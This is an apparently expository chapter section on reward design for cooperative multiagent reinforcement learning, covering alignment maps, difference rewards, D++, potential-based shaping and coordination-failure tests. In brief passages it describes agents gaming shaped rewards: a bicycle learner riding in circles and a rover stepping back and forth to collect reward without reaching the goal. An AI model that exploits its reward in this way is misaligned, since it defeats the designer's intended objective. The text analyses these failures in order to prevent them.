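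With thirty rovers, D again did best. T improved slowly after its initial gains, and P improved at first and then declined. This is roughly what the maps for the changing layout would suggest, although the chapter has no maps and the world differs in several other ways. The ranking also depended on team size. With five rovers, which rarely interfered with each other, P did as well as T. In large teams, P was worse than random behaviour, because greedy rovers crowded around a few points while random ones spread out.

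Teams trained on P did slightly better when Tumer and Agogino added noise to the rovers' sensors, which is particularly strong support for the diagnosis of P. Noise makes learning harder, so it should hurt a team that is learning useful behaviour. It helped here because the rovers learned less of the counterproductive behaviour that P encouraged.

*Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) also quantified alignment and sensitivity for a difficult rover problem. It reports that control policies evolved with aligned and sensitive rewards outperformed those evolved with the shared reward by up to 400%, and that the advantage grew in larger teams and noisier conditions. The comparable figure in the chapter measures improvement over rovers acting at random, so it does not mean that the team gathered five times as much information. These results support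 the usefulness of the two properties more than the usefulness of maps for displaying them.

### Fifty trials against 6,000

According to the abstract of the 2008 study, the maps made selecting good rewards in the changing layout two orders of magnitude faster than running a full simulation. This compares 50 trials for the maps with 6,000 for learning, a ratio of 120. The conclusion of the 2005 paper gives a more cautious estimate of "one to two orders of magnitude".

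If a trial is one episode, 6,000 trials are enough for thirty learning runs of 200 episodes each, the length that Agogino and Tumer plotted. A single run would take only four times as many trials as the maps, so most of the ratio would come from repeating the training to average out luck. Repetition is good practice, but a designer who wants only a rough comparison could use fewer runs.

Counting trials also leaves out the computation needed to compare states. Fifty episodes with thirty rovers and 15 steps produce 22,500 recorded situations. Checking ten alternatives in each would mean recalculating G 225,000 times, while 6,000 episodes contain only 90,000 time steps. In the rover problem this hardly matters, because each recalculation is a short sum. In a traffic model, the effect of changing one route may emerge only after the simulation has run for an hour, so the recalculations could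 take up all the time saved by running fewer trials.

The maps save more computation as the number of candidate rewards grows, because each new reward needs its own learning runs but can be mapped using states already recorded. They are therefore most useful for eliminating bad candidates early. In the changing layout, they would have ruled out T and P with little computation, leaving D and D(PO) for a full comparison.

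### Later uses by other researchers

There is little sign that other research groups used the maps. The clearest independent use of the two measures is by Kim and colleagues at the University of Illinois, who calculated both in games of capture the flag between two teams of five or seven agents each and plotted them as curves over training. Sensitivity rose and alignment fell slightly. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to the approximations in their method, and conclude that the two properties may naturally conflict in some environments.

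This is weak evidence that the measures predict learning. Their training method explicitly increases sensitivity, so a rising curve mainly shows that the method works as intended. They also estimated sensitivity from the agents' own learned values, using changes between consecutive time steps in place of true alternatives. The curves average over all situations, so they cannot show where in the game alignment was lost. The curves do show that the measures can be estimated in a game with sparse rewards and two competing teams, which is a much less orderly setting than the rover simulation.

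The same experiments give a reason not to rely on alignment alone. QMIX, which Kim and colleagues describe as guaranteeing full alignment, did considerably worse than their method. They suspect that its agents settled on a defensive policy of staying in their own territory because they had explored too little to discover the benefits of attacking.

The 2018 map by Klinkhammer and colleagues came closest to the originals. It showed which of two rewards was better aligned at each position, but they did not use it to predict which reward would train the better team.

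Researchers now use the alignment condition more often in proofs than in visualisations. Deshmukh and colleagues, for example, use the all-or-nothing version to prove that, when agents act in turn, subtracting a quantity that depends only on earlier agents' actions preserves alignment. Such a proof covers every situation, so a map of alignment would add nothing as long as the agents receive exactly the reward in the proof. A map would be more useful for an approximation such as D(PO), which has no such guarantee.

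The rover simulation is still a benchmark for learning methods. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026) uses it for teams that have several objectives and cannot communicate. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a version in which a point of interest counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it together, and the team learns its score only at the end of the episode.

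## Where the maps mislead or cannot be drawn

The rover simulation was easy to map. Episodes lasted 15 steps, G was a short sum, the rewards never changed during training, and a rover could raise the team's score without help. Few real problems have all of these features, and each missing feature causes a different problem for the maps.

### States that only trained agents reach

A map built from random actions covers the situations that untrained agents get into, and each square gets its own symbol even if trained agents rarely visit it. Agogino and Tumer found that this made little difference for the rovers. One likely reason is that a few random steps from the middle of the area scatter the rovers among the points of interest, so random and trained teams pass through many of the same situations.

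Tasks that need skill are different. In the cooking game Overcooked, chefs that act at random rarely have a finished soup to deliver. Suppose a reward's alignment is 0.9 while the chefs gather ingredients and 0.2 once a soup is ready. If 95% of the states recorded from random chefs come from the first stage, the average alignment is about 0.87. For trained chefs who spend half their time on each stage, it is 0.55.

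The designer can record states again partway through training and redraw the map. But teams trained on different rewards reach different states, so one set of recorded states no longer works for every candidate reward. The designer also has to start training before seeing the map, so the map saves much less training.

### Good steps that add up to a bad course

An alignment score compares alternatives at one moment, but an agent learns to increase its total reward over a whole episode. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a well-known 1998 example in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

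A rover can fail in the same way. Suppose it can only step towards a site or away from it, G rises as it gets closer, and its task ends when it arrives. It earns 1 for each step towards the site and nothing for a step away. From any square, a step closer gives a higher reward and a higher G than a step away, so the whole map would show perfect alignment. But a rover that starts four steps away earns only 4 by going straight to the site, and 10 by going back and forth for 20 steps.

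The standard remedy is potential-based shaping, which gives every state s a score Φ(s) and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the site, a step away costs 1, so going back and forth earns nothing. A designer can also look for this fault directly by adding up the rover's reward and G over complete episodes that differ only in that rover's policy.

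Single-step comparisons also miss benefits that arrive later. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, describes FLARE, a simulator in which hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a spreading fire. One of the rewards tested is a single-step difference reward. The simulator replays the step without an agent's water or digging, and the agent is rewarded for the burning its work prevented. Clearing ground well ahead of the fire prevents no burning in that step, so it earns nothing even if the cleared strip later stops the fire. An alignment map based on single steps would miss this problem, because the team's score for that step doesn't change either. Moghaddasi suggests calculating the reward over several steps to credit such work.

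In 2008 Agogino and Tumer proposed "time slices", in effect a separate map for each stage of an episode. These could show, for example, that a reward is aligned while the rovers spread out and misaligned once they have settled. Later work does not seem to have developed the idea. The 2014 rover maps are not divided by time, and the 2018 map by Klinkhammer and colleagues shows a single time step. Time slices would not expose the rover that goes back and forth either, because its reward is aligned in every slice.

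### Opposite cases in one square

Each square on a map averages over everything its two coordinates leave out. A rover has eight sensor readings, but the map keeps only two sums. The table shows two made-up situations that fall in the same square, with readings listed by quadrant.

| | Readings for points of interest | Readings for rovers | Map position | Alignment of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates among the points | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | (4, 2) | 0.1 |
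| Teammates on the other side | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | (4, 2) | 0.9 |

If both situations are equally common, the square averages 0.5, which hides the difference between them, as P's overall average did for the two rovers. If 80% of the recorded states are the second kind, the average is 0.74 and the square gets a plus sign, although trained rovers may mostly face the first kind.

Averaging over two situations is harmless if they give a rover identical readings, because the rover has to respond to both in the same way and its learning depends on the average across them. Averaging becomes harmful when the rover can sense the difference, because it can then learn the wrong behaviour in one situation and the right behaviour in the other.

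Choosing the axes by principal component analysis does not solve this, because alignment may depend on a direction in which the recorded states vary little. As a precaution, the designer can report the spread within each square as well as the average. In the example with equally common situations, the standard deviation is 0.4, a clear sign that the square needs splitting. The designer could then draw one map for states in which teammates and points of interest share a quadrant, and another for the rest.

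### Sites that need three rovers

In a tightly coupled task, a map can be blank where the designer most needs it. Klinkhammer and colleagues placed 18 rovers in a 25-by-25-unit world with 6 points of interest. A point gave no reward unless three rovers were within 4 units of it at the same time. A rover that arrives with fewer than two others nearby therefore doesn't change G.

By a rough calculation, if the rovers were scattered evenly at random, one that reached a given point would find at least two others in range about 40% of the time. Klinkhammer and colleagues also tested 30 rovers in a world with sides of 50 units, where the figure would be about 11%. In the remaining cases, the arrival is a tie, so it counts against every reward, and excluding ties would leave nothing to average.

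The rovers have the same difficulty while learning, because a rover gets nothing from T or the difference reward D for arriving first. Klinkhammer and colleagues therefore used alignment to switch rovers between policies trained on simpler rewards, one for approaching points of interest and the rest for forming groups of various sizes.

The map covers a world with two promising areas. In the lower left, many rovers surround a single point, and some are outside its range. The reward for approaching points is best aligned there, because heading for the other rovers might lead away from the point. The upper right has several points, only one of which has two rovers beside it, and the reward for approaching rovers is best aligned there. Large parts of the map are blank because G is flat in those areas.

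Teams that switched policies in this way scored highest in both worlds. Teams trained on D did only about as well as teams that followed one simple reward throughout. So did teams that trained in stages, with points that needed one rover, then two, then three.

These results support combining simple rewards, but they are weaker evidence for the alignment score. To save time, a rover looked up the most similar state in a stored set and used the policy recorded there, so a rover in a blank area still got a policy. The printed procedure for building that set moves all the rovers at once and compares two rewards with each other without explicitly comparing them with G, although the accompanying text says that changes in the team objective decide which entry to keep. Klinkhammer and colleagues also did not test teams that switched between the same policies at random, which would have shown how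 much the choice of policy mattered.

### Imagined partners

Instead of asking what the team would lose without a rover, a designer can ask what it would gain from copies of it. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, introduced a reward of this kind to give rovers a "stepping stone" towards joint actions that have not happened yet. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the formula as

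D++(i, n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] ÷ n

Setting n to −1 removes the agent instead of adding copies, and the formula becomes the ordinary D. The algorithm first compares D with the value for the largest number of copies allowed. If D is at least as large, the agent receives D. Otherwise the algorithm adds copies one at a time until the value rises, and gives the agent that value.

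Suppose a site is worth 30 if at least three rovers are there and nothing otherwise, ignoring distances. The table shows what each rover at the site receives.

| Rovers at the site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| D++ algorithm | 15 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A lone rover needs two imagined partners, so it gets half of 30. With one real partner, it needs only one imagined partner and gets the full 30. Once three rovers are present, imagined partners add nothing and the algorithm falls back on D.

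Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested teams of 12 identical rovers with 10 points of interest that needed three or six observations each, and mixed teams of nine rovers with 15 points. D++ outperformed both T and D.

An alignment map could have led a designer to reject D++. In the earlier example, site C is worth 30 only if both rovers study it. If rover 1 leaves A for C while rover 2 stays at B, G falls from 16 to 6. But D++ raises rover 1's reward from 10 to 30, because one imagined partner would complete the work at C, so the move is antialigned. Once rover 1 is at C, however, rover 2 can raise its own reward from 6 to 30 by joining it. The team then earns 30, which it could not have reached through single moves that each raised G.

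D++ can also produce a hidden coordination failure. If rover 2 cannot reach C, rover 1 can keep waiting there with a reward of 30 while the team earns 6 instead of 16. Zerbel and Tumer consider a similar problem in a surveillance task, where agents must watch every side of a building-like shape. D++ gives an agent alone at a hexagon a fifth of the hexagon's value, because it needs five partners, and an agent alone at a triangle half the triangle's value, because it needs two. If the hexagon is worth more than 2.5 times as much as the triangle, the agent gets a larger reward for going to the hexagon, even if five partners are unlikely to come.

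The proposed remedy is a supervisor, possibly a person, who occasionally suggests which partners to imagine. Suggesting partners that do nothing cuts the reward for the hexagon to zero. Teams given suggestions settled on the desired behaviour more reliably, but the supervisor has to know which joint actions to prefer.

Copies are also a poor choice when the task needs different kinds of rover, such as one with a camera, one with a drill and one with a radar. In Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer's *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, rovers using standard D++ failed to coordinate in mixed teams. The paper's alternative records which types of imagined partner have produced a reward and chooses those types more often, while still trying others. It outperformed choosing partner types at random by more than 40%. Rahmattalabi and colleagues had reported good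 results for mixed teams, so the outcome may depend on the mix of rovers and on how the calculation chooses partners.

Another approach is to make the task easier at first. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer gradually changed both the size of the world and the number of agents needed for each subtask. They report that this made learning from rare rewards easier. The staged training that did poorly in the 2018 study changed only the number of rovers needed, which may explain the difference.

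### Rewards for exploring together

D++ still requires G for a team with added members. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* adds a bonus, computed without G, that estimates how each agent's observations contribute to the team's exploration.

At each step, a fixed neural network with random weights compresses every rover's observation to four numbers. The method then compares the team's actual observations with a version in which one rover keeps its observation from the step before, as if it had not moved. For each version, it counts how many of that rover's remembered observations are similar, using the team's combined observations to decide how close counts as similar. If the counts are n for the actual observation and m for the alternative, the raw score is

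ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The algorithm reverses the sign of this score and passes it through a smooth function that keeps the bonus positive.

The reversal conflicts with the paper's explanation that a rover earns more when its actual observation fits the team's behaviour better than the alternative does. With 9 similar observations for the actual case and 3 for the alternative, the printed algorithm gives a bonus of 0.31, but with the counts swapped it gives 1.31. As printed, the method therefore gives larger bonuses for unfamiliar observations, so its success may come from a different mechanism than the one described.

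In the hardest rover tests, every member of a team of three to six had to observe a single distant point together. Rovers rewarded only for varying their own observations failed to observe the point, while those with the new bonus learned to reach high team rewards. The rover version multiplies the bonus by a point's value when a rover comes within range of it, so the bonus contains some information about the task. The paper does not compare the method with D++. According to the paper, the estimates also become less accurate as teams grow.

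The paper includes heat maps of where the rovers travelled at several stages of training. A designer can draw these even when G is flat everywhere and the team has yet to earn any reward. They show whether rovers cluster in the same places or spread out towards a distant point, but they do not measure alignment.

### The cost of situations that never happened

Calculating G for a situation that did not occur takes little computation for the original rovers. But in FLARE, it requires restoring a saved state of the simulation, including each agent's position, water supply and timers, then rerunning the simulator with one action changed.

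The simulator must also restore its random number generator, because chance differences between two runs can easily reverse the sign of a change in G. Moghaddasi tested this on 32 saved moments. When both versions of a step used the same random draws, no estimate of an agent's contribution was negative, as expected, because fighting the fire cannot increase burning in FLARE. With independent draws, 46.9% of the estimates were negative and their variance was 934 times as large. On a map drawn from such estimates, alignment scores would move towards 0.5, whatever the reward.

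Sharing random draws is less effective over a whole episode, because one changed action alters what all the agents later observe and do. Moghaddasi tried each of an agent's 20 possible actions 16 times, replaying the episode to its end each time, which takes 320 replays for one agent at one moment. For one set of trained agents, the results were still too noisy to rank the actions reliably after 256 replays per action, or 5,120 in total. Mapping thousands of states with that many replays each would be impractical.

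A learned model of the team's return takes less computation than replay, but it can predict that return accurately and still misjudge each agent's contribution. Moghaddasi examined four neural networks that predicted the team's return with R² values (the share of variation explained) between 0.91 and 0.95. They gave individual actions 9 to 16 times as much credit as replay did. The ratio was between 20 and 42 at earlier moments in the episode, measured with more replays to reduce the noise.

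An alignment map uses only signs, so an error in size alone would not affect it, but two other faults would. The networks ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although these have different abilities. Also, in 19 to 47 of the 64 cases checked for each network, all 20 actions led to the same result in every replay, yet the network gave them different credit. A map based on its predictions would fill in squares that should be blank.

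The training results support the same conclusion. The table gives the typical burn score over eight runs. This score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better.

| Reward or credit signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward from replaying one step | 20.9% |
| Local reward for work next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Credit from a learned network | 27.0% |

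Half of the policies trained on learned credit stopped changing because of a limit in the training method. Removing that limit did not help; the score was then 27.3%. These results come from one simulator and one type of network, so other models may do better. But before using a learned model to draw a map, a designer should test the model on individual actions, not only on the team's total.

Moghaddasi notes that teams of language models are easier to replay, because the text written so far determines their state. But restoring the text is not enough if the agents have already sent a message or changed a database.

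### Rewards and teams that change

A map describes one fixed reward function, but many training methods revise the reward as the agents learn. Suppose rover 1 learns from D + wP, and the designer gradually lowers w from 2 to 0. If rover 2 is at A, rover 1's move from A to B raises D by 6 and lowers P by 4, so the combined reward changes by 6 − 4w. At the start, the change is −2, so the reward discourages a move that would help the team. Once w falls below 1.5, the reward encourages the move. A map of the final reward would show no fault, even if both rovers had already settled at A and stopped exploring.

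Bahrpeyma explains that the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes a fixed Φ. A changing weight can be safe, but the designer has to build it into the potential itself. If wₖ is the weight at step k, the added reward has to be

γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

Multiplying the whole original term by wₖ is not enough. None of the shaping methods that Bahrpeyma classified both adjusted its signal according to measured performance and guaranteed that the best policies would stay the same. Bahrpeyma presents this as a gap in the reviewed methods, not as proof that the combination is impossible.

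Some rewards also depend on the agent's history or ability. A bonus for novelty shrinks as a situation becomes familiar. According to work that Bahrpeyma cites, human trainers tend to reward improvement over what the learner could already do, so the same action may earn praise early in training and none later. Because the joint state alone does not determine such rewards, a map of them must also specify the stage of training.

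The designer can redraw the map at intervals, and this need not take much computation. If the team objective hasn't changed, the stored changes in G from the first map are still valid for the same states, so the designer only has to recalculate the agents' rewards. New states also require new calculations of G.

Stored values of G stop being useful when the team or its tasks change. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) describes wildfire simulations in which agents or tasks could appear and disappear. Two standard learning algorithms earned their highest average rewards when neither changed, and rewards fell significantly when agents could come and go. The experiment measured learning rather than alignment, but a map has the same problem. If one of the three rovers needed at a site breaks down, an arrival that would have completed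 the group no longer raises G, and the designer has to recalculate that part of the map.

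## Coordination failures that sound rewards do not prevent

A team can fail under a perfectly aligned reward if its best result requires several agents to change together. Even a complete and up-to-date map describes only the reward, so to find such failures a designer has to look at the payoffs for joint choices or at the trained agents themselves.

### The climbing game

In the climbing game, a small example devised by Claus and Boutilier, two agents each pick X, Y or Z and both receive the same payoff. The last row and column of the table show the average payoff of each choice when the partner picks at random.

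| | Agent 2 picks X | Agent 2 picks Y | Agent 2 picks Z | Average for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks X | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Agent 1 picks Y | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| Agent 1 picks Z | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Average for agent 2 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The agents use a simple form of Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the payoff from each choice, and moves it towards every payoff it receives from that choice. An independent learner records only its own choice, so its Q-value for X combines the payoffs of 11, −30 and 0. While both agents are still exploring, Z is the only choice with a positive average payoff.

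Both agents therefore drift to Z, where they earn 5. With agent 1 at Z, agent 2 can get 6 by switching to Y. With agent 2 at Y, agent 1 can get 7 by switching to Y as well. Both then stay at Y, because an agent that tries X alone brings the payoff down to −30.

The reward does not cause this failure. It equals the team objective, so it is perfectly aligned, and it is also reasonably sensitive. If both agents are at Y, a move to X by either one alone changes the payoff by 37, which gives a sensitivity of 1. A difference reward would not help because it subtracts an amount that depends only on the partner's choice, so Z would still average 10 points more than X for agent 1.

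Agent 1 will prefer X only if it expects agent 2 to pick X often enough. If agent 2 splits its other choices equally between Y and Z, agent 2 has to pick X about 65% of the time. The agents would do better without Z, the safe choice. X would then average −9.5 and Y −11.5 for either agent, so both would lean towards X and the payoff of 11.

Claus and Boutilier also studied "joint action learners", which see what the partner does and keep a separate Q-value for every pair of choices. Such an agent can learn that (X, X) gives a reward of 11. But when it chooses an action, it weights each possible reward by how often its partner has made the corresponding choice, so X still looks bad while the partner is exploring. In a simple matching game, these learners did only slightly better than independent ones.

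In a second game, two agents each receive 10 if both pick X or both pick Z, 2 if both pick Y, and a penalty k if one picks X and the other Z. They receive 0 for any other pair. Against a partner who picks at random, X averages (10 + k)/3 and Y averages 2/3, so Y looks better once k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of several penalties and found that larger penalties made the best outcomes less likely. At −100, the agents were almost certain to settle on Y.

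### Shadowed choices and tied solutions

Fulda and Ventura explain failures like these with a theorem about cooperative Q-learners. They call a team cooperative if any joint choice that is best for one agent is best for all, even if the agents' rewards differ elsewhere. They prove that such a team reaches its best result if three conditions hold:

1. Each agent learns a best response to what the others do.
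2. No agent's best response rules out a joint choice that would pay it more.
3. Only one joint choice is best for everyone.

The first condition can fail because each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn, so the usual guarantee that Q-learning converges no longer holds. In practice, agents often reach a best response anyway, because an equilibrium tends to reinforce itself.

Fulda and Ventura call a failure of the second condition "action shadowing". An agent's best response shadows a joint choice if that joint choice would give the agent a higher reward than any joint choice containing the best response. In the climbing game, once an agent's partner has settled on Y, the agent's best response is also Y. Y never yields more than 7, so it shadows the joint choice that yields 11. In the earlier example of site C, a rover's best response of staying at A shadowed the joint choice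 of C, where both rovers could have earned 30.

When the third condition fails, the team has an equilibrium selection problem, as the original two rovers did when (A, B) and (B, A) tied. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a team can still succeed when one fails.

A designer can change the task so that each agent has one choice that is best whatever the others do, which removes shadowing, or so that there is only one best joint solution. Fulda and Ventura prefer to change the learning algorithm, because the same learner can then handle many tasks. In one method they review, each agent remembers the highest reward each choice has produced and ignores the average. In the climbing game, agent 1 would remember 11 for X, 7 for Y and 6 for Z, and agent 2 would also rank X first, so they would reach the best result.

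This optimism works only when rewards are predictable. Suppose the pair that gives 6 instead gave 14 or −2 with equal probability. Its average would still be 6, but agent 1 would store 14 for Z and agent 2 would store 14 for Y, so they would settle on that pair. A variant for random rewards adds a bonus to the Q-value instead of replacing it, and works in some versions of the climbing game but not all.

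To resolve ties, a designer can impose a convention, such as driving on the right, or let the agents adjust gradually until their choices fit together. Fulda and Ventura combined gradual adjustment with joint Q-values in an algorithm called Incremental Policy Learning. An agent becomes slightly more likely to repeat a choice whenever that choice brings a reward at least as high as the agent's highest stored Q-value.

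In one test, two agents had five choices each. Five of the 25 joint choices gave both agents a reward of 25, and the rest gave each agent a random whole-number reward from 0 to 24. The agents did not always find a best joint choice, because they sometimes committed before their Q-values were accurate. Slower adjustment gave better results. Scale is the larger obstacle, since with ten agents and five choices each, every agent would need about 9.8 million joint Q-values.

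### Plotting where learners end up

A payoff table shows which joint choices are stable, but not which one the learners will reach. 't Hoen and Tuyls (2004), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics*, plotted this for two Q-learners using equations from evolutionary game theory. For agent 1, the probability xᵢ of making choice i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = ατxᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] + αxᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)

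Here A is the agent's payoff table, y contains the partner's probabilities, and α is the learning rate. The setting τ controls how strongly the agent favours choices with high Q-values. The first term makes a choice more likely if its payoff is higher than the agent's current average. The second term represents exploration and pulls the probabilities back towards an even mix.

When each agent has two choices, its behaviour can be described by the probability that it picks the first, so every combination of the two agents' behaviours is a point in a square. An arrow at each point shows the direction in which learning will change their behaviour. 't Hoen and Tuyls applied this to two agents choosing between two tasks. Each agent earns 1 if they choose different tasks. If they choose the same one, a random draw gives 1 to one agent and nothing to the other.

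With τ = 10, the arrows lead away from the centre to the two corners where the agents do different tasks. Q-learners starting from 25 points followed the predicted paths and reached the full team score. With τ = 2, the plots predict that the agents would keep exploring too much and choose their preferred task only about 83% of the time. The reward is the same in both cases, so a reward map could not reveal the problem.

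't Hoen and Tuyls also plotted how the arrows change under the wonderful life utility, which penalises an agent for choosing a task that another agent has already chosen. With two agents, the changes are slight and push the pair away from sharing a task. This reward mattered much more in teams of 100 or more agents, where ordinary learners completed at most about 80% of the tasks, while learners with the wonderful life utility solved the problem efficiently.

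The method needs both the payoffs and a model of the learning rule. Its plots are also hard to draw for larger problems. Even the climbing game, in which two agents each have three choices, would need a four-dimensional plot.

### Agents that learn their own extra rewards

Another possible remedy is to let each agent learn an extra reward that guides it towards useful behaviour. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested this in Simple Spread, a game in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. A small neural network for each agent computed the extra reward from that agent's own observations. Over three training runs of 5,000 episodes each, these agents averaged a score of −24.20. Independent learners without the extra network averaged −23.19, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.421).

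Learned rewards also did not increase the average number of landmarks covered, a measure that does not depend on how Akella calculated the scores. Agents covered an average of 0.89 out of 3 landmarks with learned rewards and 0.96 without them. Three runs are too few to establish that the two methods perform equally well. The experiment is also not a pure test of coordination under sound rewards, because nothing kept the learned rewards aligned with the team objective.

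The comparison with centralised training is much less reliable. MAPPO, which trains the agents with a shared network that takes the whole state as input, scored +1.92, and Akella attributes the 26-point gap to the limits of decentralised learning. But the game's own reward can never be positive, because it is minus a sum of distances, with further deductions for collisions. MAPPO's score must therefore include bonuses for approaching or covering landmarks.

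Akella writes that all three methods received these bonuses, but the table of settings lists them only for MAPPO and the independent learners. Akella also does not state whether the reported scores include them. MAPPO covered just 0.27 landmarks, which Akella attributes to more strategic positioning that reduced the total distance. Better positions cannot turn a negative reward into a positive one, so the gap must be at least partly due to different scales. The result gives no usable estimate of how much centralised training helps.

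### Measuring how the team works together

Two teams can earn nearly the same score while coordinating very differently. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, measured such differences in STAT, a simulation in which agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents pick the same task at the same moment, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a time step. Cardei and colleagues record four quantities:

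- **Assignment conflicts:** the number of tasks that more than one agent picks at the same moment.
- **Forced idling:** the number of agents that have to wait because they lost a conflict.
- **Assignment diversity:** the number of different tasks that the agents keep once STAT has settled the conflicts.
- **Throughput:** the number of completed tasks divided by the number of time steps.

If five agents pick tasks 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, there is one conflict, one agent idles and the diversity is 4. If all five pick task 1, there is still only one conflict, but four agents idle and the diversity is 1.

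The table compares two training methods in a setting with five agents and 50 tasks on a 50-by-30 grid. MAA2C trains agents with a central network that evaluates the whole situation, and IQL trains independent Q-learners. A decision point is a time step when at least one agent picks a task.

| | MAA2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2,671.79 | 2,674.91 |
| Conflicts per decision point | 0.032 | 0.124 |
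| Agents forced to idle per decision point | 0.033 | 0.218 |
| Diversity per agent | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Throughput | 0.189 | 0.189 |

The independent learners had almost four times as many conflicts and more than six times as much forced idling, yet their return was 0.1% higher. This pair is not unusual. Of 276 comparisons between methods, the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other in 121, and in 38 of those, one method had at least twice as much forced idling as the other.

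The conflicts barely affect the return because each one wastes so little time. Every decision point assigns at least one task, so an episode can have at most 50 decision points. The independent learners therefore lost at most about 11 time steps to idling, out of roughly 1,300 for the whole team. Process measures show that agents duplicate each other's choices, but the designer still has to work out whether the duplication matters. It would matter far more if two rovers noticed a conflict only after both had driven to the same rock.

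Cardei and colleagues also tested whether penalising conflicts would stop them. In a setting with five agents and 12 tasks, they subtracted 1 from the training reward for every agent that lost a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 22.4% for FDQN, a centralised method, by 11.7% for QMIX and by 3.8% for IQL. The return on the original task changed by less than 0.4% in each case.

Many conflicts remained, particularly among the independent learners. One likely reason is that the penalty lowers the reward for sharing a task without determining which agent should give way. The two rovers had the same difficulty with a difference reward.

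A team can also have a low conflict rate because its robots do little work. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, teams trained with MAPPO had 0.16% of their forward moves blocked, compared with 2.27% for IPPO, which trains each robot independently. But the MAPPO teams averaged 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.71 for the IPPO teams. Cardei and colleagues therefore advise reading process measures together with task results.

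### Agents that expect different returns

To use process measures, a designer must know what a conflict looks like. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more general warning sign, which is a large disagreement between agents about the return they expect from the same situation. Agents trained on one shared reward should expect similar returns, so a large disagreement suggests that they may not coordinate well there.

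Let Vᵢ(s) be agent i's highest Q-value in state s, which is the return it expects if it makes its best choice. The total disagreement is

gap(s) = Σ |Vᵢ(s) − Vⱼ(s)|

where the sum covers every pair of agents. If three agents expect returns of 100, 90 and 20, the gap is 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. A state counts as having a "Q-value gap" if this sum is above a threshold λ.

Gross and colleagues use the gap to choose which starting states to test. They first run 25 episodes and set a threshold, λ, at the 90th percentile of the gaps in their starting states, so that about one state in ten passes. They then run only the states that pass. A threshold based on only 25 episodes is imprecise, so the share that passed usually ranged from 4% to 25%.

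The researchers tested the filter in four environments with a budget of 1,000 episodes, repeating each experiment 25 times. In some teams the agents shared one Q-network, and in others each agent trained its own. The researchers added the filter to random selection of starting states and to a genetic search that repeatedly combines and alters the starting states that gave the worst results. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% of random tests, so the failure rate for random testing is about 0.050 by definition.

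The table gives failure rates among the episodes that each method ran. In Speaker Listener, one agent has to direct another to the correct landmark. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight.

| Environment and network | Random | Random with filter | Genetic | Genetic with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, shared | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.182 |
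| Speaker Listener, separate | 0.050 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.227 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.150 | 0.203 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.207 | 0.059 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

In the first row, the increase from 0.050 to 0.182 combines the genetic search with the filter. The search alone reached 0.080. The filter also reduced the number of episodes run from 25,000 to 3,395, so the combination found fewer failures in total, 619 compared with 2,012 for the search alone. The filter is most useful when each episode takes a lot of time or compute to run.

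The filter was harmful in Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network. It selected fewer failures than random testing and cancelled most of the benefit of genetic search. In Knight Wizard Zombies, the filter made no real difference, because the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward. In 85% of the shared-network failures in that environment, the gap never exceeded the threshold during the episode.

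Other failures develop too late for the filter to catch. In Simple Spread with two separately trained agents, 22% of failures had a gap at the start and another 60% developed one during the episode. Monitoring the gap throughout the episode could therefore help, but not for agents that share a network, because their failures and ordinary episodes were about equally likely to develop a gap.

The filter also depends on accurate Q-values. For some partly trained teams with a shared network, it selected failures about half as often as random testing did. It is therefore a poor guide early in training, when a designer could most easily make changes.

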